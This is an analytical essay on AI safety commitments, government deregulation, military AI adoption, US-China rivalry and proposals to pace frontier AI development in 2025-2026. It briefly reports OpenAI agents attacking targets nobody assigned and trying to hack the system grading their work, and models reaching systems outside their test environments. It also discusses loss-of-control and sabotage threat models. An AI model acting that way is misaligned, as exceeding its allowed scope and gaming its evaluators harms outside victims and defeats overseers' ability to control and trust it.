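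In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to check new models for serious risks, down from months. Its sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Its framework, published that month, also says more frequent releases require tests that can keep up with a "faster cadence". A shorter test isn't necessarily worse if software can do in a day what took experts a month. But people testing whether a model can help someone plan a complicated attack may need weeks to try different approaches, and automated tests may miss what they would have found.

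Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the clearest case of a company changing its commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that dropping this commitment reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

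Anthropic gives a more specific reason in the policy itself. It worries that the world could become less safe if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. But it adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment because of something it expected rivals to do. That forecast is weaker grounds than the confirmed lapse that OpenAI's clause requires, though it may have been wise to change the rule before a crisis, when people could still discuss it calmly.

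In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thinks that attributing the change to competitive pressure is oversimplified but not wrong. He reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some now think no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. If rivals agree, they will be less willing to rely on Anthropic's promise to match their precautions, and the promise will be less useful as a way out of a race.

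In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, which was already true. The old policy mattered because it required Anthropic to pause in certain circumstances, even if pausing was expensive.

### When companies held back

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but decided not to release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. This supports the view that one company's restraint achieves little, although Anthropic may have delayed the race by a few months.

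OpenAI showed restraint for a different reason in 2026. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. A model reaches Critical, the level above High, if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

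OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also began to monitor its models much more closely during training and testing, which used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it was monitoring. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It gave its models' abilities and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for these measures, and did not mention competitors.

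The delay was short. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning, the company released the model with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted the strongest hacking functions, even though this would also prevent some legitimate computer security work. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* included isolating models during research among the company's general methods, so at least some of the new precautions outlasted the pause.

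OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but in August some Astra training continued in places that met the new security requirements. OpenAI could defend this by arguing that those requirements were the safeguards, or that it hadn't yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described the revision as still under way.

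The episode shows that a leading company can stop some of its most important work for weeks without waiting for its rivals. The company had strong reasons of its own to stop, since another breach could have led to lawsuits and lost customers. A company has less reason to stop when other people would suffer most of the harm.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, and Anthropic wants a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither gives a number, so outsiders can't easily tell when a company has lowered its standard. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies have used the supposed race with China and speculation about human extinction to take over a decision that belongs to the public.

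Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, start from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped develop nuclear power. Starr separated the engineers' task of estimating how likely a technology is to hurt people from society's task of deciding how much of that risk to tolerate. Society's decision sets a risk threshold, a level above which someone has to act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered comparable to the ordinary risks of daily life, and a much lower target for designers. He thought a society that left both tasks to technical experts was showing signs of autocracy.

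Engineers can then test a system against the threshold. Safety equipment is commonly sorted into four categories. Equipment in the strictest may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and in the least strict up to once in ten. To show that a system meets its target, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies have borrowed the term for much vaguer claims, such as that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the catastrophe or saying how unlikely it has to be. They call this "safety revisionism".

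They also think the race argument is self-defeating. If the United States puts poorly tested AI into its armed forces and power stations to stay ahead of China, it gives China more weaknesses to exploit. For example, an attacker who tampered with a commercial model's training data could affect every military system built on that model.

Starr's example shows that a country can set strict limits on a technology during an arms race, but those limits applied to civilian power stations, not to the weapons the superpowers were racing to build. Nuclear weapons tests in the same period exposed soldiers and civilians to fallout.

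Khlaaf and Myers West are also too quick to dismiss tests of what a model can do. They want engineers to assess each system for a specific use, the way regulators certify an aircraft design. That works for a system that helps doctors read X-rays. But a general model that millions of people can ask for help with a cyberattack has no single use to assess, so its developer needs to know what it can do. They called many claims about such abilities speculative in 2025, and a year later OpenAI had a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws on its own.

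Anthropic partly agrees with their point about who should decide, which does not depend on that dispute. Its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate, but for now Anthropic judges its own.

### Whether stopping alone would make things worse

The companies' main reply to their critics is that if one of them stopped, less careful developers would take the lead. Anthropic predicts that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that responsible developers would no longer be able to do safety research. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

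This is a good argument against a permanent halt by one company. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its customers would move to its competitors, and its researchers would probably follow. The argument is much weaker against a pause of a few weeks, which OpenAI survived in August. It also does not apply to safeguards that take little time, such as better monitoring of a model already on sale, unless they cost so much that the company can no longer compete.

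The reply also depends on the company staying more careful than the rivals it is trying to keep up with. If it relaxes each safeguard that slows it down, that difference shrinks, and so does the company's reason to be at the frontier. A company could make its claim easier to check by saying in advance which safeguards it would keep even if that meant losing its lead. OpenAI's clause commits it only to keeping stronger safeguards than the rival, so its safeguards could become quite weak if the rival's were weaker still.

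A law could set minimum safety rules for all the companies at once, at least within one country. GovAI notes that company policies have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. To comply with the Californian and European rules, OpenAI wrote a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers smaller disasters than the first, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Under its rule on safeguards, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, with no exception for what competitors do.

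Karpf argues that outside supervision works in banking because the government requires it and can impose large fines. The new document also has some legal backing, since OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements. But OpenAI still decides which risks are acceptable, so a rival's careless release could influence that decision even if the rule doesn't mention it.

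## How governments use the race to cut rules, speed up military AI and press rivals

A law setting the same minimum safety rules for every company would stop them from citing one another as a reason to lower their safeguards. But legislators hear a similar argument about competition with China. American officials have used it to remove AI rules, speed up military use of AI and restrict what China can buy. Chinese officials make a version of it about the United States.

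### Removing rules

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's joint statement on AI.

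Vance's case against regulation was mostly economic, and its merits don't depend on whether China has an AI industry. Other American officials have tied regulation more closely to competition with China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls their reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The table draws on that article and on *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), a working paper by the historian Niall Ferguson.

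| Date | Action | Argument from the race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | Its safeguards threatened American technological leadership | Developers of the largest models lose their federal reporting duties |
| May 2025 | The House of Representatives votes to ban state AI regulation for ten years | Without the ban, China would win | The Senate removes the ban |
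| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development | State laws must not obstruct "global AI dominance" | States keep writing AI laws |
| May 2026 | Trump shelves an order on voluntary reviews of new models | The United States is leading China and nothing should get in the way | He signs a weaker version on 2 June |

Trump also pressured the states directly. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, he told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules before giving it money for AI. That December he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. State legislatures have continued to take up AI measures despite both steps. Ferguson cites a count of about 370 in the first part of 2026, nearly a third of them from chambers with Republican majorities.

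The administration has meanwhile restricted some American models. Under the June order, companies may submit powerful new models for government review 30 days before release. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes what followed as a de facto secret licensing system. The government applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which kept them off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The center, a liberal think tank that opposes much of what Trump does, wants the government to publish the rules.

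These rules exempt Chinese models that anyone can download, so an American company can face a restriction in the United States that a Chinese competitor does not. Lehane had warned that state laws would have this effect, but here the White House caused it. The episode also suggests that officials who talk about the race still accept some delay when a model frightens them enough.

### What Trump agreed to in September 2026

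On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in AI development "because the Chinese won't pause." Five days later House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress would not take the lead on AI safety rules. According to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, a Global Times article that drew on American press reports, Johnson accepted the need for guardrails but called losing the lead to China a "national security threat".

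Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes a summit without major breakthroughs. As the summit ended, Trump told reporters that he would "rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", and that people who wanted to put on the brakes were trying to stop American progress (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he said that governing AI with Xi would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

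Bessent and Trump reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Bessent meant that the United States could not risk stopping while China continued, an ordinary necessity claim that China could weaken by agreeing to slow down. Trump meant that a country far ahead has nothing to gain from cooperation. But a country with a large lead could slow down and still be ahead, which is a reason to doubt that it must take risks. If caution is too dangerous when the lead is small and unnecessary when it is large, no measurement of China's progress could support caution.

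A channel for reporting incidents doesn't require governments to give technology away, which Trump may reasonably have wanted to avoid. One government can warn another that a model has escaped its test environment without explaining how to build the model.

At home, Trump chose a voluntary agreement. Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. It calls for controls inside each company, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that it creates no new legal requirements, although the signatories accept that laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies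 were now accepting responsibility for safety.

Trump repeated his position when he met Xi again in Shenzhen in November. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi said AI must remain under human control. Xi had said much the same during his September visit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Neither of Xi's statements committed China to slowing down, so Bessent could still be right about what Beijing would do.

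### Whether deregulation makes a country safer

Abiri accepts the goal of national security and, without asking whether the race is real, argues that dropping safety rules fails to achieve it. He writes that the policy can work only if an early lead lasts, rules slow development enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment removes.

Abiri's main evidence on whether a lead lasts comes from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and attracted $109 billion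 in private investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

Abiri attributes the convergence to how easily AI spreads. The cost of running a model of a given ability fell 280-fold in two years. Developers published the weights of about two thirds of the foundation models released in 2023. Researchers also change jobs often and take their experience with them.

These figures show that a particular ability does not remain exclusive for long, but the United States could stay ahead by producing new abilities as the old ones spread. Measured in time rather than test scores, the best Chinese models were still three to eight months behind in 2026. Small score differences can also mislead when both models are close to full marks, as they were on the general knowledge test.

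Whether skipping a safeguard lengthens the lead depends on how the rival catches up. Suppose an American company skips a two-month test and releases a model in March instead of May. If a Chinese company needs four months to copy a released model, it catches up in July instead of September, and the American lead is still four months. If the Chinese company is working independently and will finish in September either way, the lead grows from four months to six. Abiri's evidence about copying therefore weakens the case for rushing releases more than the case for rushing research that the company keeps private.

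Abiri thinks that good rules can speed up AI development by reducing uncertainty, and he says that companies report this. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules. One review of that research found that these rules had generally small effects on competitiveness and encouraged cleaner technology. Abiri goes further and credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD, but this explanation leaves out subsidies, cheaper batteries and other factors.

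China's AI rules are a better comparison than pollution limits, since a few months may matter in AI. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese companies narrowed the gap while these rules were in force. But Chinese officials had dropped a stricter draft that would have required a licence before any release. Abiri cites reporting that they did so to support the industry, so they evidently believed some rules would slow companies down.

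The delay also depends on the rule. Publishing a safety policy takes a company's lawyers a few days. The American export controls kept Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, a real delay but a small part of a lead of several months. A requirement to wait a year for a licence would use up the whole lead. A politician who says that "regulation" would let China win has not said how much of the lead the country would lose.

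Abiri argues that weaker rules reduce security by making cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then spreading the knowledge needed for biological weapons, and eventually leaving countries with AI they can't control. American companies' own reports support part of this argument. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached systems outside their test environments. The victims included American organisations, and the incidents did not depend on China leading in AI.

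But the incidents alone don't show that particular rules would have prevented such harm, as Abiri needs to show. A duty to report accidents, for example, would not have stopped the first one. Speed can also improve security, as when Mythos Preview found flaws in the Firefox browser before attackers had a similar tool. Whether a safeguard reduces or improves security depends on who would otherwise get the dangerous ability first, so a test for cyberattacks may affect security differently from a test for help with biological weapons.

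Abiri calls all three promises of deregulation false. His evidence is enough to reject the general claim that fewer rules make a country safer, but not to rule out every exception. He concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if one year of superiority brought decisive benefits. People who expect superintelligence soon believe it would, so his figures on how quickly chatbots converge won't persuade them.

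### The Pentagon's choice of speed over alignment

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon as secretary of war, issued a strategy memo for making the armed forces "AI-first". He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told officials that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

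Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for making a system pursue the aims its makers intend. If he meant that, he was telling the armed forces to accept AI that might misbehave. Officials also use it for agreement between offices, and elsewhere in the memo he ordered existing policies to align with his own. The sentence comes in a paragraph about how quickly the department learns and adopts new systems, which fits the second meaning. Either meaning is possible, so the sentence alone does not prove that he accepted unsafe AI.

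His orders are clearer than that sentence:

- The department's AI office should be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and this will be a main criterion for choosing suppliers.
- Officials should remove "blockers", among which Hegseth lists testing and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring.
- A Barrier Removal Board will meet monthly and may waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
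- Officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war".
- Every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

The board's power could matter a great deal because many military safety rules are the department's own policies, including its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires testing and senior review. Hegseth listed no exceptions, though other officials or the law may still limit what the board can waive.

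The 30-day deadline does not rule out serious testing. If a company submits a model for the voluntary review a month before release, government testers could have about 60 days in all. Tests that need longer would have to continue after soldiers had started using the model. The measurements requested in the memo cover speed, use and effect on missions, but do not include a count of accidents, which would show whether 60 days was enough.

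The memo says that the United States is ahead of its adversaries and must build on that lead, but it does not name China or estimate any rival's progress. It also does not compare the harm from delay across different uses, which range from office work to the kill chain, the military's term for the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Hegseth applied the same judgement to all of them, that speed outweighs imperfect alignment. That may well be true for travel claims, where a mistake wastes an hour of somebody's time, but a model that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher could kill everyone on board.

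### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" soon led to a conflict with Anthropic. American defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about citizens.

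The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would keep it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

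Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He had told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If that was true, he could have bought AI from them, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. By Hegseth's own account, then, the premise that he had no less drastic option was weak.

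The department had a better argument than the one it made in public, which was that an army has reason to worry if a supplier might change software it relies on in wartime. But in court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Anthropic also turned out to have no access to Claude once the model was running in a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin wrote that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" and ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism.

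Judges in Washington, D.C., took a different view of a parallel designation under another rule. In April an appeals panel refused to suspend it after weighing financial harm to one company against the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

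Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), and Morse expects the court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. Other suppliers have seen that they too may be excluded if they keep a safeguard the department dislikes, even one that only forbids uses they consider unsafe.

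### Chip controls

On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration restricted the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Commerce Department said the Chinese military used supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the aim was to limit China's military capacity and that the administration was "not seeking a decoupling from China". Many observers thought the aim was broader. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, quotes one expert who thought the controls would "choke off China's access to the future of AI" and another who thought the economic damage was out of proportion to the military concern.

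Both descriptions can be accurate, because the same chips can train a weapons system or a shopping assistant. In this study, his Oxford thesis, Brian Kot traces how that overlap changed American policy. From the 1990s, Washington approved sales for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. This policy works only if officials can tell civilian from military use. Under Xi, China has drawn its private companies and armed forces closer together. American officials increasingly doubted that civilian buyers would keep chips from the military, so they moved towards restrictions on the whole country.

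The controls have left Chinese AI companies with far less computing power than American ones, but they have not put Chinese models years behind. Abiri notes that Chinese companies stockpiled chips, rented computing power and found ways to train models more cheaply. He infers that the controls may eventually strengthen China. That is possible, but the companies might have become more efficient anyway and made more progress with more chips. DeepSeek's founder suggested as much when he named the chip ban as his main problem.

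China also controls supplies the United States needs. It restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and retaliated against American chipmakers. In a November 2025 deal, it agreed to end both measures, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). American officials who estimate how much chip controls will hurt China should therefore also account for how China could retaliate.

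### A Manhattan Project and the threat of sabotage

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress create a Manhattan Project for AGI. Congress has not done so. Trump compared his Genesis Mission of November 2025 to the Manhattan Project, but that programme builds computing and AI tools for scientific research and does not put the leading AI companies under a single government project.

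*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an AGI Manhattan Project would be dangerous even if its managers were careful. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, both of whom had urged Washington to compete harder with China. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect China to try to stop such a project. It would spy on the work, then secretly sabotage it, for example by hacking the machines that train the model. If that failed, it could openly attack power stations or data centres. The United States would do the same to a Chinese project.

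Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power will attack because the other would destroy it in return. They think the great powers are already in this position, and want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection. If it works, neither country tries to dominate the other through AI, and both keep developing less threatening systems.

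Whether a government would carry out the threat depends on how likely it thinks the rival project is to succeed and how likely sabotage is to start a war. If, for example, Chinese leaders thought an American project had a 20 per cent chance of letting the United States dominate China, sabotage might cut that to 5 per cent but carry a separate 10 per cent chance of war. The combined chance of domination or war would then be 14.5 per cent, so leaders who considered the two equally bad would attack. They would hold back if the chance of war were 20 per cent, because the combined chance would rise to 24 per cent. They would also hold back if the chance of war stayed at 10 per cent but they gave the project only a 10 per cent chance of success to begin with. American boasts about a new Manhattan Project could therefore make an attack more likely by raising that estimate, even if the project had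 little chance of success.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, replied in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. A missile launch is easy to recognise and the retaliation is devastating. Progress in AI is gradual and much of it is invisible, so a government may not know when a rival has crossed a line. Sabotage may also only delay a rival, which can keep copies of its models and move training to other data centres.

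An uncertain threat can still make a government cautious, as supporters can argue, but the uncertainty also makes mistakes more likely. In 1960 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union had 200 missile launchers when it had four. A similar mistake about an AI project could lead a government to attack a data centre that was training a customer service model.

Threatening sabotage is also risky, so its supporters have to consider alternatives such as Ferguson's. He compares the present to the late 1950s and early 1960s, when nuclear competition led to the Cuban missile crisis, and argues for moving quickly to détente and AI arms control before a similar crisis occurs. The United States and the Soviet Union did later limit their nuclear arsenals, but only after years of dangerous rivalry, and they could count each other's missile silos from space.

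### The view from Beijing

A security dilemma occurs when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second state responds, and the first takes the response as proof that it was right to worry. This can happen even if neither state wants a conflict. Kot argues that the dilemma is worse for technologies with both civilian and military uses, because neither state can be sure which use the other intends.

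He applies this to American fears about China, but it also applies to Chinese fears about the United States. A Chinese official who read Hegseth's memo would learn that the Pentagon intends to give the military the newest commercial models within 30 days of release. The official could also read that an American company lost all its federal business after refusing two military uses. Officials in Beijing may see OpenAI and Google as being as closely tied to the American military as officials in Washington think Huawei is to China's. Judge Lin's ruling is evidence that American companies can resist in ways Chinese ones cannot, though it did not get Claude back into the Pentagon.

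Chinese leaders used the language of competition long before the chip controls. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that China should occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In April 2025 he called for self-reliance and for mastery of advanced chips and basic software, and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. Abiri reads such statements as describing a "zero-sum contest for national survival". The words he quotes are milder, and he admits that evidence about Beijing's intentions is circumstantial because its debates are secret.

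Jinghan Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) argues that the central government's talk of AI as a security matter appealed to people at home because of China's memory of falling behind foreign powers in technology and the Party's concern for its own survival. Zeng thought the language could backfire by turning China inward and cutting it off from the foreign partners it needed to lead in AI. He wrote before the October 2022 chip controls, so they can't have created this language, although they gave Chinese officials a much better example to cite.

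Because American export controls could cut off its access to foreign chips, China has good reason to make its own, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone. But American officials can read the same effort as preparation for a conflict in which sanctions would no longer hurt China. The dilemma explains how two defensive governments could reach this point, but it doesn't show that both are defensive. If Beijing does want to dominate its neighbours, American reassurance will not stop it.

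In public, Chinese officials present themselves as the side that wants cooperation. After Amodei called for a slowdown that preserved the American lead, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Chen's article also quotes the scholar Xin Qiang, who said that AI governance should not become a way to lock in existing advantages. His objection has some merit, since a pause at today's level would leave the United States ahead. But a Chinese government that wanted to catch up without interference would make the same objection.

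China's state broadcaster made a more specific proposal in a post before the September talks. It proposed that the two countries distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and that Washington prove any rules would bind American companies before asking China to accept them. The Center for American Progress considers the first condition a useful starting point and thinks the United States already largely meets the second, given state-level investigations of OpenAI and the audits that Illinois will require. The center warns against reading too much into one post, and also suggests that Beijing may be more afraid of an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model than of a Chinese company doing so.

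If so, each government sees the other as the danger, as PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) suggests: "They each see the other as the problem". An American promise to go faster for the sake of safety would then alarm the people it was meant to restrain.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public and does not cover access to models through websites or apps. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Many people in China did not believe Raimondo when she described the American controls in similarly limited terms.

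The draft is milder than the American chip controls, and companies can still publish their models, but it could change what each side knows about the other. If registration and licensing lead Chinese companies to publish less, American researchers will have fewer models to test, and estimates of China's progress will depend more on guesswork.

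## How fear of AI itself is used to argue for slowing down

Officials who warn that a rival is catching up usually want to go faster. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies also warned of a threat to survival, but the threat was AI itself and they wanted to slow down. Written out, their argument is another necessity claim:

1. AI that people can't control is close.
2. Losing control of it would be disastrous and hard to reverse.
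3. At the present pace, the safety work will not be finished in time.
4. Nothing less drastic than a slowdown would be enough.

Conclusion: governments and companies should take exceptional measures, such as halting training, letting competitors agree on a speed limit, or placing inspectors inside companies.

The argument for slowing down presents humanity as the thing in danger, which makes it an attempt at macrosecuritization. But the proposed measures carry their own risks. A slowdown could help China take the lead, and companies that meet to discuss how fast to develop AI could also use the meetings to keep prices up. If AI would speed up medicine, delay would also lead to more deaths. Dario Amodei, who made the most prominent case for slowing down, is aware of this risk and wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

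The argument for slowing down needs all four premises, just as the argument about China does. For example, if AI agents escape from a test environment because of a faulty lock that would take a week to replace with a better one, the escape does not justify a year's delay.

### From an option to pause to a speed limit

The proposals became more demanding as the year went on. On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and trains its own successors. Anthropic warned that faults in today's models could compound as models build new ones, "until we lose control of them". It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, and said it expected to use that option if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would only change who was in front.

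*Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) described this as urging an industrywide pause. The report asked only for the means to make a pause possible, which did not exist. Anthropic pointed out that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. Someone would also have to decide what should start a pause, what should end it and who would judge.

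Days later Amodei went further in a policy essay, saying he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In the essay, he called the evidence of AI's power and risks "undeniable", citing the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the incident involving Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked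 computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

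He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied "Dario is right" within hours. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to give evaluators the same access. Altman did not say in the post how much OpenAI would slow down.

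By November, outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic, and the White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. In his sequel, Amodei called for a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still rejected a halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

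### How one person can fear both China and AI

Amodei makes both necessity claims, and they are compatible if each limits the other, as the invented figures below illustrate. A developer can delay its next system to make it safer, but a longer delay gives a hostile rival more chance to dominate. For simplicity, the figures assume that only one of the two disasters can happen.

| Delay | Losing control of AI | Domination by the rival | Either disaster |
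|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2% | 22% |
| 3 months | 15% | 3% | 18% |
| 6 months | 12% | 10% | 22% |
| 12 months | 9% | 30% | 39% |

Someone who considers the two disasters equally bad should delay for three months, while someone who thinks domination by the rival would be only a quarter as bad as the other disaster should delay for six. Both are weighing one danger against another, so neither can say that the need to survive leaves only one choice.

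The two claims conflict when the safety work needs more time than the lead provides. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but by most measurements China is three to eight months behind. The United States could take an extra year without losing its lead only if China slowed down too, either by agreement or because it had less American work to copy.

The two warnings also differ on whether developers can control powerful AI. The warning about China assumes that they can, while the warning about AI is that they may not be able to. This isn't quite the contradiction Bauschard calls it, since a developer might have an 80 per cent chance of keeping control and still fear the other 20. But the lower the chance of keeping control, the less there is to gain from building the system first. If nobody could control it, an American system would be as dangerous as a Chinese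 one, and the only reason to stay ahead would be to stop others from building it.

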